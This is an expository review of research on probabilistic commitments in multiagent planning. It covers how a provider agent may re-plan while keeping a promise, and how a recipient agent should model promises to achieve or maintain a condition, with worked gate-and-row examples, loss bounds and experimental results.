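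Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) withdrew the earlier method in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*. They write that it could violate the commitment "in subtle ways", and add in a note that it generally performed correctly but a dishonest provider could exploit it in corner cases. Dishonesty does not seem necessary, since the provider in the table follows the algorithm exactly and still breaks its promise.

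Their new condition is the safe rule. When the provider re-plans in state sₜ, it first computes the chance of success that its old policy would have from there:

pₜ = Pr(u at time T is u* | sₜ, old policy)

The probability takes into account everything the provider has learnt, including about its own actions. The new policy must succeed from sₜ with probability at least pₜ, and the article proves that this keeps the original promise by adding up the cases as above. In one example, an agent promises to reach a place by time 2 with probability 0.8. If chance takes it to a state from which its old plan would certainly have got there, it must still go. If chance takes it to a state from which no plan could get there with probability 0.8, and the old plan did not rely on success from there, it may simply maximise its reward.

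The safe rule can keep a provider from benefiting from what it learns. In the table, a provider on plan 1 gains nothing from learning the cost in X, while one using Extended Belief State saves 0.20 by delivering in X only when the cost is 1, and in Y half of the time. The provider has to arrange this before it knows where it will end up, because once it is in X it can no longer promise to deliver more often in Y. To make good use of new information and still keep its commitment, a provider has to plan for at least some of that information in advance.

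### Why a promise can look wrong halfway through

This difficulty is older than the work on commitments. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses an example that Haviv published in 1996. An agent must keep its expected share of time in bad states to 0.125 or less. With probability 0.5, it gets trapped in a region where the share is 0.2. Otherwise, it reaches a state y and can choose between a region that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 but has a share of 0.1. The $20 region would be allowed if the agent started from y, but it is not allowed from the beginning, because the average of 0.2 and 0.1 is 0.15. So an agent that reaches y has to take the $10 region because it could have been trapped in the region with a share of 0.2, even though it was not.

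Without a constraint, an optimal policy remains optimal for the same problem at every state it leads to. This is Bellman's principle, on which most methods for solving MDPs rely. Chong and colleagues show that a form of the principle still holds if the constraint changes along the way. In Haviv's example, the other region has used up part of the allowance, leaving a limit of 0.05 at y. The updated probability pₜ has a similar role for a promise. Chong and colleagues concede that changing the constraint will not satisfy everyone, since it is natural to want decisions that ignore events that can no longer happen.

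A commitment requires the provider to give up that freedom. When the provider reaches X, it knows that it will never be in Y. But it promised 0.5 on the understanding that it would deliver in X. If it now reconsiders as though Y had never been possible, the recipient loses the half that the promise depended on.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) also object to such plans in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a rover can drive through either of two tunnels and must keep its expected wheel damage to 5 or less. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks in A, the expected damage there is 8, and if it reports none, the expected damage is 2. The average is 5, which meets the limit, so under the optimal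 plan the rover drives through A even after its sensor reports rocks. A rover that re-planned at that point would choose B. Ho and colleagues call the original behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and propose that the constraint should hold again after every possible history.

This seems right for a rover with wheels to protect, but it would be far too strict for a promise about an unreliable switch, where a single failed try could put a faithful robot in breach. The safe rule only requires the provider to preserve whatever chance of success its plan still had.

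Their objection does apply to cases where a plan gives up on delivery. Under plan 1, the safe rule allows a provider in Y to deliver but does not require it to, even if delivering turns out to take almost no sacrifice and the recipient badly needs it. This is a real loss for a cooperative pair, though a better promise or a message during execution might avoid it.

### When the provider is unsure what its actions do

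So far the provider has known how reliable its switch is. If it doesn't, it may learn after making a promise that keeping it is harder than it believed. Suppose the switch works with probability 0.9 or 0.5 on each try, with both equally likely. Two tries open the gate with probability 0.99 if the switch is good and 0.75 if it is bad. The most the provider can promise is the average, 0.87.

If the first try fails, the probability that the switch is bad rises from 1/2 to 5/6 by Bayes' rule, and the chance that a second try will work falls from 0.70 to 0.57. The robot is still acting in good faith if it tries again, because its promise of 0.87 already allowed for a failed first try. If it changes plans instead, the new plan must have at least a 0.57 probability of success under its updated beliefs.

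This limits how faithful agents may change their plans. A provider that learns of a better way to deliver may use it, but learning that its promise was too optimistic does not excuse it from trying as hard. The rule does not require it to improve, however. If the robot finds a second switch that nearly always works, it may keep using the poor one, because its old policy still fulfils the commitment.

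The 2020 article extends the three earlier algorithms to this kind of uncertainty. The provider now has a list of possible environments that may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards. Commitment-Constrained Full Lookahead plans for everything the provider might learn, as Extended Belief State did. Commitment-Constrained No-Lookahead chooses actions based only on the current physical state. Commitment-Constrained Lookahead (CCL) plans for what the provider may learn in its first L steps and keeps the provider's belief fixed after that. The iterative version, CCIL, runs CCL again every I steps, using the updated probability pₜ each time.

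Unknown transitions make the program harder to solve. The same policy produces different occupancy measures in each possible environment, and requiring all of them to describe one policy adds a quadratic constraint that many solvers cannot handle. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the provider to deterministic choices after the first L steps, because they can express those choices with binary variables. If only rewards are uncertain, the program stays linear.

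Looking further ahead never hurts if only rewards are uncertain, but it can hurt if transitions are uncertain too. In the article's proof, chance sends an agent through one of two places and then back to a common one. The agent's last two moves have to match. With L = 1, it can remember which place it passed through and use this as a coin toss to choose both moves, and this policy is worth 0.4. With L = 2, it no longer remembers the place when it needs to choose, and its best policy is worth 0.

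A test in a small maze measured the value of this kind of planning. The provider could close a door to block a strong wind that slowed the recipient. The provider did not initially know the reward for going to the door, but could find out by taking one step towards it.

| Provider's behaviour | Probability that the door closes | Provider's reward | Recipient's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
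| Pursues its own reward and sends a forecast | 1/3 | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| Promises 0.7 and plans around the news | 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| Always closes the door | 1 | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

With a promise of 0.7, the provider lost only 0.55, and the recipient gained 3.46. The provider could choose to keep its promise mostly when it would lose little by making the trip.

The RockSample tests compared the algorithms on speed. Each rock was good with probability 1/2, and the rover earned 1 for sampling a good rock and lost 1 for sampling a bad one. The rover had promised to leave the grid by the horizon with probability 1.

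| Problem | Algorithm | Expected reward | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 grid, 2 rocks, 10 steps | CCL, L = 4 | 0.64 | 7.5 |
| 2 × 2 grid, 2 rocks, 10 steps | CCL, L = 8 | 0.90 | 710 |
| 2 × 2 grid, 2 rocks, 10 steps | CCIL, L = 3, I = 1 | 1.01 | 34 |
| 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks, 15 steps | CCL, L = 4 | 0.90 | 113 |
| 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks, 15 steps | CCL, L = 5 | Out of memory | n/a |
| 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks, 15 steps | CCIL, L = 2, I = 2 | 1.31 | 132 |
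| 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks, 15 steps | CCIL, L = 3, I = 3 | 1.34 | 634 |

The best possible rewards are close to 1.0 for the small problem and 1.5 for the large one. Looking two steps ahead and re-planning every two steps gets much closer to these than looking four steps ahead once, in about the same computing time.

These results are stronger evidence about efficiency than about the safe rule. A promise of probability 1 has to succeed from every state the rover can reach, so pₜ is always 1 and never needs adjusting. The possible environments in RockSample also differ only in their rewards. A harder test for the rule was a problem in which an agent watches noisy signals for 50 steps and must sound an alarm soon after a change. The agent had promised to avoid a false alarm with probability 0.8. CCIL with L = 6 and I = 3 earned 0.31 in 33 seconds, while the deepest CCL that finished within the time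 limit earned 0.16 in 761 seconds. With L = 4, re-planning every step earned 0.28, but re-planning every four steps earned only 0.09, no more than not re-planning at all. The agent probably had to re-plan so often because its beliefs changed at every step.

### The same guarantee in every environment

In a small maze from the 2020 article, an agent has promised to reach the exit by the horizon with probability 0.5. The maze is empty, contains food, or contains fire, with equal probability. The agent's best policy is to find out which maze it is in, stay if there is food, and leave otherwise. It keeps its promise because it reaches the exit two times out of three, but the recipient will wait in vain whenever the maze contains food.

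*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) defines a promise that would rule this out. The provider has a list of possible environments but no prior probabilities for them, and its policy must deliver with probability at least p in each one. With a promise of 0.5, the agent would have to leave the food at least half the time.

Without a prior, the provider can't maximise its average reward either, so it picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the environments. Its regret in an environment is the difference between the reward it gets there and the most it could have got by keeping the same promise with a policy chosen for that environment. When it re-plans, it applies the safe rule separately to each environment it has not yet ruled out, so the new policy has to match the old one's chance of success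 in each.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a problem with two states, A and B, in which the agent must finish in A. One action moves the agent between the states for no reward. A second gives a reward of 2 in A and 3 in B. A third gives an unknown reward, which is 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B. Over 13 steps, the maximum regret was 21 for an agent that always minimised its regret for the next step alone, 31 for one that picked the best of the policies designed for a single environment, and 22 for one that planned without using what it learnt. It was only 5 for an agent that used three steps of lookahead, and the same for one that used one step of lookahead but re-planned at every step. Both of these agents try the third action in each state, repeat whatever gives the highest reward, and return to A in time. In the worst case, the third action gives 1 in A and 0 in B, and the regret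 of 5 is the reward the agent loses by trying it.

In a second test, the agent did not know how many cells of a corridor were slippery, and it had promised to reach its goal with probability 0.6. A moderate lookahead L did better than a large one. The agent's policy had to be deterministic, but with a moderate L it could use the random outcomes on the slippery cells in place of a coin toss to choose its actions.

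The stronger guarantee limits what a provider can promise. The robot whose switch might be good or bad could promise 0.87 on average, but only 0.75 if the promise must hold for both kinds of switch. If it also has to allow for a dead switch, it can promise nothing, however unlikely a dead switch is. An average, though, can mislead a recipient that depends on the same switch every day. That recipient will find the gate open either 99% or 75% of the time, and 75% is less than the 0.87 led it to expect. Averages suit a recipient that deals with many providers, while one that depends on a single provider has more reason to ask for the worst case.

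Under both versions, the provider can still re-plan, which makes its behavior less predictable to the recipient. Zhang et al. conclude in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* that some promises need more detailed terms, even if those terms reduce the agents' autonomy.

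## How a recipient should model a promise to bring something about

The provider may still change its plans, so the recipient knows only that the gate will be open at time T with probability at least p. It must guess the rest before taking its first step.

### One probability for many time steps

The recipient can model the provider's influence as a list P[0], P[1], …, P[H], where P[h] is the probability that the feature is on (has the value the recipient wants) at time h, and H is the horizon. An achievement commitment is a promise to turn on a feature that starts off, so P[0] = 0. If the feature can change only once, the probabilities can rise but never fall. The commitment also requires P[T] ≥ p. Zhang and colleagues call an influence admissible if it meets these conditions.

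Suppose the gate will be open at time 6 with probability exactly 0.9, and count only probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. The probabilities for times 1 to 5 can still take 2,002 different combinations.

The recipient plans with one list, its guess, while the provider produces another, the true influence. The resulting loss is the suboptimality of the guess:

Suboptimality = V(best plan for the true influence) − V(best plan for the guess)

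Both values are what the plan earns under the true influence, so a wrong guess does no harm if it leads to the same actions as the right one.

The gate may also open at a time the recipient had guessed was impossible. The recipient then has no instructions for the state it is in, so it plans again from that state.

### Five ways to fill the gap

Zhang and colleagues' 2023 article compares five models a recipient could use. The last column of the table applies them to a recipient that starts at location 4 and is promised that the gate will be open at time 3 with probability 0.9.

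| Model | What the recipient assumes | P[1], P[2], P[3] |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal enablement | The feature is on for as little time as the promise allows: it turns on at T or not at all | 0, 0, 0.9 |
| Maximal enablement | The feature turns on at the first step or not at all | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Constant change | The probability of turning on is the same at every step up to T | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Minimal value timing | The feature turns on at the single time that gives the recipient's best plan the lowest value | 0, 0, 0.9 |
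| Minimax regret timing | The feature turns on at the single time whose best plan has the smallest maximum loss over all possible times | 0, 0, 0.9 |

In all five models, the recipient assumes that a feature that is still off at T will stay off.

The first two models take little computation. With constant change, the recipient makes only one plan, but that plan has to allow for an opening at every step. The last two models take the most computation. For a promise about time 20, minimal value timing requires 20 plans, and minimax regret timing also requires testing each plan against 20 possible opening times.

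Earlier researchers, including Witwicki and Durfee, used minimal enablement because it seemed sensible. Zhang and colleagues proved that it limits how much the recipient can lose.

### Why it is safe to expect the latest opening

From location 4, the left end is four steps away and the right end is five. The recipient earns −4 if the gate is always open and −5 if it is always shut, so having the gate open is worth 1 to it.

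With minimal enablement, the recipient expects the gate to open at time 3 or never. It walks left and reaches location 1 at time 3. The penalty for the trip is 4 if the gate is open and 10 if it is shut, because time then runs out before the recipient can reach the other end. The average penalty is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, which is lower than the penalty of 5 for walking right.

With maximal enablement, the recipient expects the gate to open at time 1 or never. It takes one step left and checks the gate. If the gate is still shut, the recipient concludes that it will never open and turns back. The whole trip then costs 7, unless the gate opens soon enough for the recipient to turn round again.

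The next table shows what each recipient earns on average if the gate opens at the given time with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays shut.

| Gate opens at time | Best possible | Minimal enablement | Maximal enablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.3 | −4.6 | −4.3 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −4.6 | −6.1 |
| 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −7.0 |

The pessimistic recipient always earns the −4.6 it planned for, and loses at most 0.3 by not knowing the true timing. If the gate opens at time 3, the optimistic recipient loses 2.4 because it gives up on the promise when the provider is about to keep it. That loss is more than twice what the gate is worth to the recipient.

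The general proof for minimal enablement has five steps:

1. Suppose the feature turns on before T. The recipient can carry on until T as if it were still off, and then continue as planned. It gets at least as much as it expected to get if the feature turned on at T. If it makes a new plan instead, that plan is at least as good.
2. Suppose the feature never turns on. Everything then happens as it does in the recipient's model.
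3. The feature turns on by T with probability p, both in the model and in reality. So on average the recipient earns at least the value that it planned for.
4. This planned value is at least V_off, the value of the best plan when the feature is always off, because the recipient could have ignored the promise.
5. No plan can earn more than V_on, the value of the best plan when the feature is always on.

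Therefore:

Suboptimality ≤ V_on − V_off

The recipient can lose no more than the feature is worth to it. If the timing surprises the recipient, it is still at least as well off as it expected, so its only losses are missed opportunities.

The loss can be as large as this bound. Suppose the recipient is at location 3 and has a promise that the gate will certainly be open by time 6. If it expects the gate to open at time 6, going left takes 7 time steps and going right takes 6, so it goes right. The gate actually opens at time 2. By then the recipient is at location 5, five steps from the left end and four from the right, so it keeps going right and takes 6 time steps in total. If it had known the gate would open at time 2, it would have gone left and taken 3. The loss is 3, which equals the bound, V_on − V_off = −3 − (−6) = 3.

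The provider in this example need not be trying to mislead anyone. Zhang and colleagues construct a provider that walks along a row towards its own reward and may open the gate at a switch it passes on the way. By moving the switch, they can make the gate open at any time up to T while the provider still follows its best policy. If this provider is sure it will pass the switch by time 2, it should promise time 2 instead of time 6. The recipient would then go left and lose nothing.

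### What the proof assumes

**The feature changes at most once.** The recipient can safely act on an early opening only if the gate then stays open. Suppose the gate in the last example opens at time 1, shuts at time 4 and opens again at time 6. At time 1, the recipient is at location 4, sees that the gate is open and turns left. It reaches location 1 at time 4, just as the gate shuts, and waits until time 6. The trip takes 7 time steps, while a recipient that had known the timing would have gone straight to the gate and taken 3. The loss of 4 exceeds the bound of 3.

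The recipient may also have a reason to be optimistic when a feature turns on and then off again. If the gate will be open only briefly, a recipient that plans for the latest possible opening may arrive too late to use it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the recipient might do better to plan for an early opening, but they leave this case to future work.

**The feature never hurts the recipient.** A state with the feature on must give at least as much reward as the same state with it off. The recipient must also have an optimal plan in which every action it takes while the feature is off would have the same effect if the feature were on. For example, a recipient waiting at a shut gate should stand still. If it pushed against the gate and the gate had opened early, it would go through and no longer be where its plan expected.

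Suppose that opening the gate lets in a wind so strong that the recipient cannot walk right. The recipient has again gone right because of the promise about time 6, and is at location 5 when the gate opens at time 2. It must turn round, and it reaches the left end at time 7. It planned to finish at time 6 and could have finished at time 3, so its loss is again 4 against a bound of 3. The early opening makes the recipient finish later than it planned, and the first step of the proof fails.

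**The proof assumes that the provider does no more than it promised.** P[T] is exactly p, and a feature that is off at T stays off. Zhang and colleagues argue that this usually holds where commitments are useful, because a provider that gives something up to help will not help more than it has to. They add that if the provider could not avoid doing better than the promise, the two agents would have agreed on the better promise. The recipient would have no reason to object, since they proved in their work on choosing commitments that the recipient's value never falls as p rises.

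The bound on the loss does not seem to need this assumption. If the gate opens more often than promised, or after the promised time, the recipient can ignore this as before. It still earns at least V_off, and nobody can earn more than V_on. The reason for the loss does change. If the provider promises to open the gate at time 2 with probability 0.5 but always opens it then, the recipient at location 3 goes right and incurs a penalty of 6 instead of 3, mainly because the promise was too modest.

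The proof assumes that the provider keeps its promise. Suppose the recipient at location 4 trusts the promise of 0.9, but the provider never opens the gate. The recipient's trip then has a cost of 10 when it could have had a cost of 5, and this loss is five times what the gate is worth. Pessimism about timing therefore does not protect a recipient from a false promise.

### Why the other models can do worse

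For an achievement commitment, minimal value timing leads to the same plan value as minimal enablement, so it gives the same bound. If the feature turns on earlier, the recipient can behave as though it had turned on later, so the latest time gives the lowest value. Searching for the worst time therefore takes extra computation without changing the bound.

Constant change doesn't give the bound. Suppose the recipient at location 4 has a promise of 0.95 for time 5. It assumes the gate opens at each step with probability 0.19, so it goes left, with an expected cost of about 4.9. If the gate can open only at time 5, the expected cost of going left is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.2. Going right would have cost 5, so the recipient loses 1.2, which is more than the gate's value of 1. With minimal enablement, it would have gone right.

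Zhang and colleagues searched for such cases in versions of the gate problem with a horizon of 20 and a reward of up to 10 for reaching the left end. They report that maximal enablement lost 4.7 where the bound was 4, and constant change lost 4.0 where the bound was 3.

The article also reports that minimax regret timing lost 5.8 where the bound was 4, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. Minimax regret timing chooses the timing with the smallest maximum loss, and its options include minimal enablement, whose maximum loss is within the bound. Its own maximum loss should therefore be within the bound too. In the reported case, the gate is certain to open and all rewards are whole numbers, so a loss of 5.8 should not be possible. The calculation may have treated states outside the recipient's plan differently from how the article describes. The counterexamples above show that the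 claim holds for maximal enablement and constant change, but it looks doubtful for minimax regret timing.

*Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning* (2015) uses optimistic guesses to calculate upper bounds on how much part of a team could earn. The bounds still hold if the other agents could never bring about what was guessed, but they are looser. V_on has the same role in the bound above. Optimistic guesses become a problem when a recipient acts on them.

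For an arbitrary guess, there is a more general bound. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, prove that an agent that plans with the wrong influence loses at most

2 × h² × R × E

where h is the number of steps, R is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and E is the largest error in the guess. To find E, they add up the absolute differences between the true and guessed probabilities at each step, for each possible history, and take the largest total.

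In the gate example that reached the bound of 3, h is 10 and R is 1. The recipient assigns zero probability to the gate opening at the step when it actually opens, so E takes its maximum value of 2. The general bound is then 2 × 100 × 1 × 2 = 400, although the recipient can never lose more than 10. The achievement bound is much smaller here because it depends on the direction of the error instead of its size. Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that taking the worst error over all histories may be too conservative, but their general bound also covers features that hurt the agent or change many times, and it shrinks to zero as the guess improves.

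They also propose learning the influence from data instead of guessing it. They simulated the whole system many times, trained a neural network to predict the outside events that affected one agent, and let that agent plan with the predictions. They tested this on a rover that gets help from a satellite, a traffic light in a network of four intersections, and a pair of firefighters. In all three, the agent received more reward as the predictions improved, and the rover's plans were close to optimal after six passes through the training data. A recipient that has a simulator of the provider, or a long record of its behaviour, could do the same. A recipient that has just received its first promise from a stranger has nothing to learn from, but it can still use minimal enablement, which needs only T and p.

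### How much recipients lose on average

A bound shows how bad the worst case can be, but not how often cases near it occur. Zhang and colleagues first measured this for the recipient at location 3 with a horizon of 20. They varied the promised time and probability, and tested each model against each single opening time up to T. Minimal enablement had the lowest losses overall, followed closely by minimax regret timing. The other two models, maximal enablement and constant change, had the highest.

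Losses tended to grow with both the time T and the probability p. If T is 1, there is no earlier step to guess about, so there is no loss. A later T adds steps at which the gate might open, and a higher p makes more depend on when it opens.

An earlier test by Zhang et al. relaxed the assumption that nothing happens after the promised time, T, by letting the gate change after it. The provider moved around a ring of four cells, and each time it entered one of them, the gate had a 0.5 probability of changing. Minimal enablement was still among the best models for achievement. In one variant, the provider also told the recipient how likely the gate was to be open at time 1 and halfway to T. This made comparatively little difference, which suggests that a single time and probability are usually enough for this kind of promise.

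The main experiment in the 2023 article used randomly generated providers, each with ten states, three actions, and random probabilities of moving between states. One state turned the feature on, and the provider could never leave it. In any other state, the provider earned a random reward between 0 and 1 for each action. It earned nothing once it had turned the feature on, so helping the recipient meant giving up its own future rewards.

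With only these three actions, providers could seldom promise an early opening with high probability. In three further settings, Zhang and colleagues added a fourth action that could take the provider straight to the helpful state, and set its average chance of success near 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

Each recipient faced a random version of the gate problem, with a starting location from 1 to 8, a reward from 0 to 10 for reaching the left end, and a horizon of 20. Each setting had 2,500 random pairs of provider and recipient. For each pair, Zhang and colleagues tested three promises: the one with the highest value for the provider, the one with the highest value for the recipient, and the one with the highest joint value. The provider then followed its own best policy for keeping the promise, so the gate could open at many different times.

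Each loss is a percentage of V_on − V_off, so 100% means the recipient lost everything the gate was worth to it. The first four columns of figures show the average loss for the promise with the highest joint value, and the last column shows the range across all three promises and all four settings.

| Recipient's model | No fourth action | Success near 0 | Success near 0.5 | Success near 0.9 | Range over all twelve cases |
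|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal enablement or minimal value timing | 0.27% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.01–0.40% |
| Maximal enablement | 29.25% | 14.81% | 31.69% | 32.40% | 2.69–38.08% |
| Constant change | 0.06% | 0.01% | 10.66% | 52.79% | 0.01–52.79% |
| Minimax regret timing | 7.78% | 6.01% | 9.67% | 9.58% | 0.66–10.15% |

Minimal enablement's average loss never exceeded 0.40%. Constant change did better in five of the twelve cases, by at most 0.21 percentage points, but far worse in two others.

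The providers' rewards probably explain both results. A provider with no quick way to turn the feature on has to start early and rely on chance, so the probability rises gradually, much as it does under constant change. A provider with an action that works 90% of the time can keep collecting its own rewards until just before the deadline and then use it. The gate then tends to open about when a pessimistic recipient expects, while a recipient that assumes constant change may go to the gate far too soon. When the promise was the best one for the recipient, assuming constant change lost only 0.01% in the same setting. Such promises tend to have an early T, so the recipient has little to guess about when the gate will open.

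These results are good evidence that the worst case is rare when the provider prefers to delay. The providers were not designed to defeat any particular model, and with 2,500 pairs per setting, the averages for minimal enablement have standard errors of 0.03 percentage points or less. The method of choosing promises may have favoured minimal enablement a little, because Zhang and colleagues used that model to define the recipient's value of a promise. But this can't explain the model's low losses on the promises that were best for the provider, because those promises did not depend on the recipient's model.

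The averages do not show how a pessimistic recipient would fare with a provider that prefers to help early. In these problems, the provider can earn rewards only before the feature turns on, so it has reason to delay. A delivery robot that passes the gate at the start of its round has the opposite incentive, and could produce the example in which the recipient loses everything the gate is worth. The recipients also all faced versions of one problem. If their starting locations and rewards were equally likely, almost a quarter of them would have done at least as well by going right even with the gate open, so no model could have lost them anything.

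The size of the losses in other settings therefore depends on when providers there prefer to act. The bound holds whatever they prefer, as long as they keep their promises and the other conditions of the proof are met. Zhang and colleagues applied the same five models to promises to preserve a condition. For those promises, expecting the worst at the first step offers much less protection.

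## How a recipient should model a promise to keep something as it is

A maintenance commitment is a promise to preserve a condition that already holds. Zhang and colleagues introduce the idea with an example in which a household robot wants to close a door to clean behind it, but another agent needs the door to stay open a little longer. The robot can clean elsewhere first, but moving other doors may cause a draft that blows this one shut. The robot promises that the door will still be open at time T with probability at least p, and it may close the door after T.

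Several research groups found that agents coordinate less well with promises to keep something as it is than with achievement commitments. Zhang et al. argue that the difficulty lies with the recipient, whereas those groups had assumed that the provider has the harder job.

### The provider's problem hardly changes

Suppose that the gate in the row of ten locations starts open and can change only once. The provider keeps the commitment (T, p) if it follows a policy for which

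Pr(gate open at time T | gate open at time 0) ≥ p

A gate that is open at time T must have been open all along, so this one inequality covers the whole period. The provider uses the same linear program as before, except for the feature's starting value.

The recipient's uncertainty also looks like a mirror image of the earlier case. The list of probabilities P now starts at 1 and can only fall, and P[T] must be at least p. If the gate will be open at time 6 with probability exactly 0.1, and we allow only probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, there are again 2,002 possible lists for times 1 to 5.

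Minimal enablement, the safe model for achievement commitments, also has a counterpart for promises to keep something as it is. The recipient assumes that the gate will be open for as little time as the promise allows. It expects the gate to shut at time 1 with probability 1 − p, and otherwise to stay open until T and shut immediately afterwards.

### A pessimist who turns back

Zhang and colleagues show that this model can fail badly. The recipient starts at location 3 with a horizon of ten steps. The provider promises that the gate will be open until time 4, with a probability just above 0. In fact, the gate stays open until time 4 and then almost certainly shuts. A recipient that knew this would walk straight left, pass through the gate on its third step, and incur a penalty of 3. The recipient that uses minimal enablement does the following:

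| Time | Location | Gate | What the recipient expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Open | The gate will almost certainly shut at time 1, so it walks right |
| 1 | 4 | Open | The gate will now stay open until time 4, so it turns back |
| 2 | 3 | Open | The same |
| 3 | 2 | Open | The same |
| 4 | 1 | Shut | The gate will stay shut, and the far end is eight steps away |

Time runs out before the recipient reaches the far end, so it incurs a penalty of 10. Its loss is 7, while the bound for achievement commitments would allow a loss of 3 (the difference between a penalty of 3 with the gate always open and 6 with it always shut). The recipient would have done better to ignore the gate and keep walking right.

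The recipient's mistake was to see an open gate and conclude that it would stay open. Under an achievement commitment, the recipient can safely act on an early opening because the gate will not shut again. But under a maintenance commitment, a gate that is still open may shut at any moment. Minimal enablement leaves out this continuing risk because it puts all of the risk before time T into the first step. A recipient that uses it and sees an open gate at time 1 therefore becomes certain that the gate will stay open until T.

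The worst time for the gate to shut is just before the recipient walks through it, because by then the recipient has put the most effort into reaching it and is farthest from the other exit.

The loss can be any multiple of the earlier bound. For example, a recipient with plenty of time might start at location 48 in a row of 100. The left end is 48 steps away and the right end 51, so the gate is again worth 3. The recipient steps right, sees that the gate is still open, and walks back to it. If the gate shuts as the recipient arrives at time 49, the recipient has to walk 98 more steps. The trip takes 147 steps instead of 48, a loss of 99.

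In the version by Zhang et al., the row is longer and the agent has 15 steps. It earns 1 for every step it spends at either end. It would have earned 10 by walking straight to the gate and 6 by ignoring the gate, but it turns back and earns nothing.

All these examples use a promise with a probability at or near 0, which promises almost nothing. An achievement commitment with such a low probability is harmless, because the recipient plans as if the gate will stay shut and changes its plan only if the gate actually opens. A maintenance commitment with the same probability still has a deadline, and a recipient using minimal enablement treats that deadline as reliable once the first step has passed.

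### The other four models

Zhang and colleagues looked for similar failures in all five models, using the ten-location row with a horizon of 20. The recipient always starts at location 3.

| Recipient's model | Promised T and p | Gate may shut at time | Reported loss | Bound for achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal enablement | 4, near 0 | 4 | 8.8 | 3 |
| Maximal enablement | 3, near 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 3 |
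| Constant change | 7, 0.1 | 2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Minimal value timing | 7, 0.3 | 6 | 14.9 | 12 |
| Minimax regret timing | 4, near 0 | 4 | 8.8 | 3 |

With maximal enablement, the recipient expects the gate to stay open until time 3, which is long enough to get through. It therefore walks left, but reaches location 1 just as the gate shuts at time 2. The trip costs 10, whereas walking right would have cost 6.

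With constant change, the recipient spreads the risk evenly over the seven steps. It believes the gate will be open at time 2 with probability 0.74, so it walks left, but the true probability is 0.1. Its average cost is 9.3, 3.3 more than the cost of walking right.

Minimal value timing was designed to handle the worst closing time, but it fails when the recipient also gets a reward of 9 for reaching the left end. The closing time that gives the recipient's best plan the lowest value is time 2, just before it would have walked through the gate. The recipient therefore walks right for two steps and, if the gate is still open at time 2, turns back from location 5, expecting the gate to stay open until time 7. It reaches location 1 at time 6, when the gate shuts with probability 0.7. The method fails because it finds the worst closing time for a direct walk, but the plan the recipient then makes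 has a different worst closing time.

The figure for minimax regret timing is again hard to reconcile with the definition. If the recipient in that case expects the gate to shut at time 2, it walks right and never has a reason to turn back. Its total penalty is 6 whatever happens, so it loses at most 3. Minimax regret timing picks the closing time with the smallest maximum loss, so it should also lose at most 3. The reported 8.8 therefore doesn't show that the model exceeds the bound, although it might in other cases. The counterexamples for the other four models are correct when worked through, apart from small differences in two figures (9 instead of 8.8, and 15.2 instead of 14.9).

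### Is a bound impossible?

In the abstract of their 2023 article, Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that for maintenance "no such bounds on suboptimality risk are possible". But in the body they give only counterexamples for five models, and say they believe that no bounded strategy exists but cannot be certain.

A sixth candidate is to make the pessimistic assumption again at every step, so that while the gate is open, the recipient always expects it to shut at the next step with probability 1 − p. The reason for doing this is that if the gate is still open at time h, the probability that it will be open at T is P[T]/P[h], which is still at least p. In the first counterexample, the recipient keeps walking right and loses only 3. But this candidate does badly in the case where minimal value timing failed. The recipient walks right twice, waits for one step at location 5, and then walks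 back towards the gate because by then every alternative looks worse. If the gate shuts with probability 0.7 just as the recipient arrives at time 7, the expected loss is 16.2, above the bound of 12.

The recipient can still stay within the bound simply by ignoring the promise. As long as an open gate never hurts the recipient, a plan that assumes the gate is always shut earns at least V_off, so the loss is again at most V_on − V_off.

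Ignoring every promise would be wasteful. The recipient can instead work out the lowest average reward each plan could earn under any influence the promise allows, then choose the plan for which this figure is highest. Ignoring the gate is one of the available plans, so the chosen plan also guarantees at least V_off and has the same bound on its loss.

If the recipient at location 3 walks straight left, the worst closing time is time 2, and the threshold for p is 4/7, the same as for a gate that might never open. So the recipient should walk straight left if the promise covers time 2 and p is above 4/7, and otherwise it should walk right. With the reward of 9 at the left end and p = 0.3, walking straight left guarantees an average of −5.2, compared with −6 for ignoring the gate. In the case where minimal value timing lost 14.9, this recipient would lose nothing, because it would be through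 the gate by time 3.

Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, a recipient that directly minimises its worst-case loss in its own problem. That recipient would also stay within the bound, since it too could choose to ignore the gate. Their belief that no bounded strategy exists therefore seems right, at most, for recipients that plan around a single guessed list of probabilities. They do show that the simple guess that works for achievement commitments doesn't work here. The alternative takes more computation, because the recipient has to compare whole plans against every possible closing time. It can also be overcautious. At p = 0.5 the recipient walks right and incurs a penalty of 6, even if the provider always leaves the gate open long enough for it to get through in three steps.

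### How much recipients lose on average

Zhang and colleagues first tested the recipient at location 3 against each possible closing time up to T. Minimal enablement and minimax regret timing had the highest losses, although they had the lowest for achievement commitments. Maximal enablement had the lowest average loss, but its largest losses were high when the gate was very likely to close. Constant change had a higher average loss, but its largest losses were consistently smaller. Every model's losses tended to grow as the deadline got later and the gate became more likely to close.

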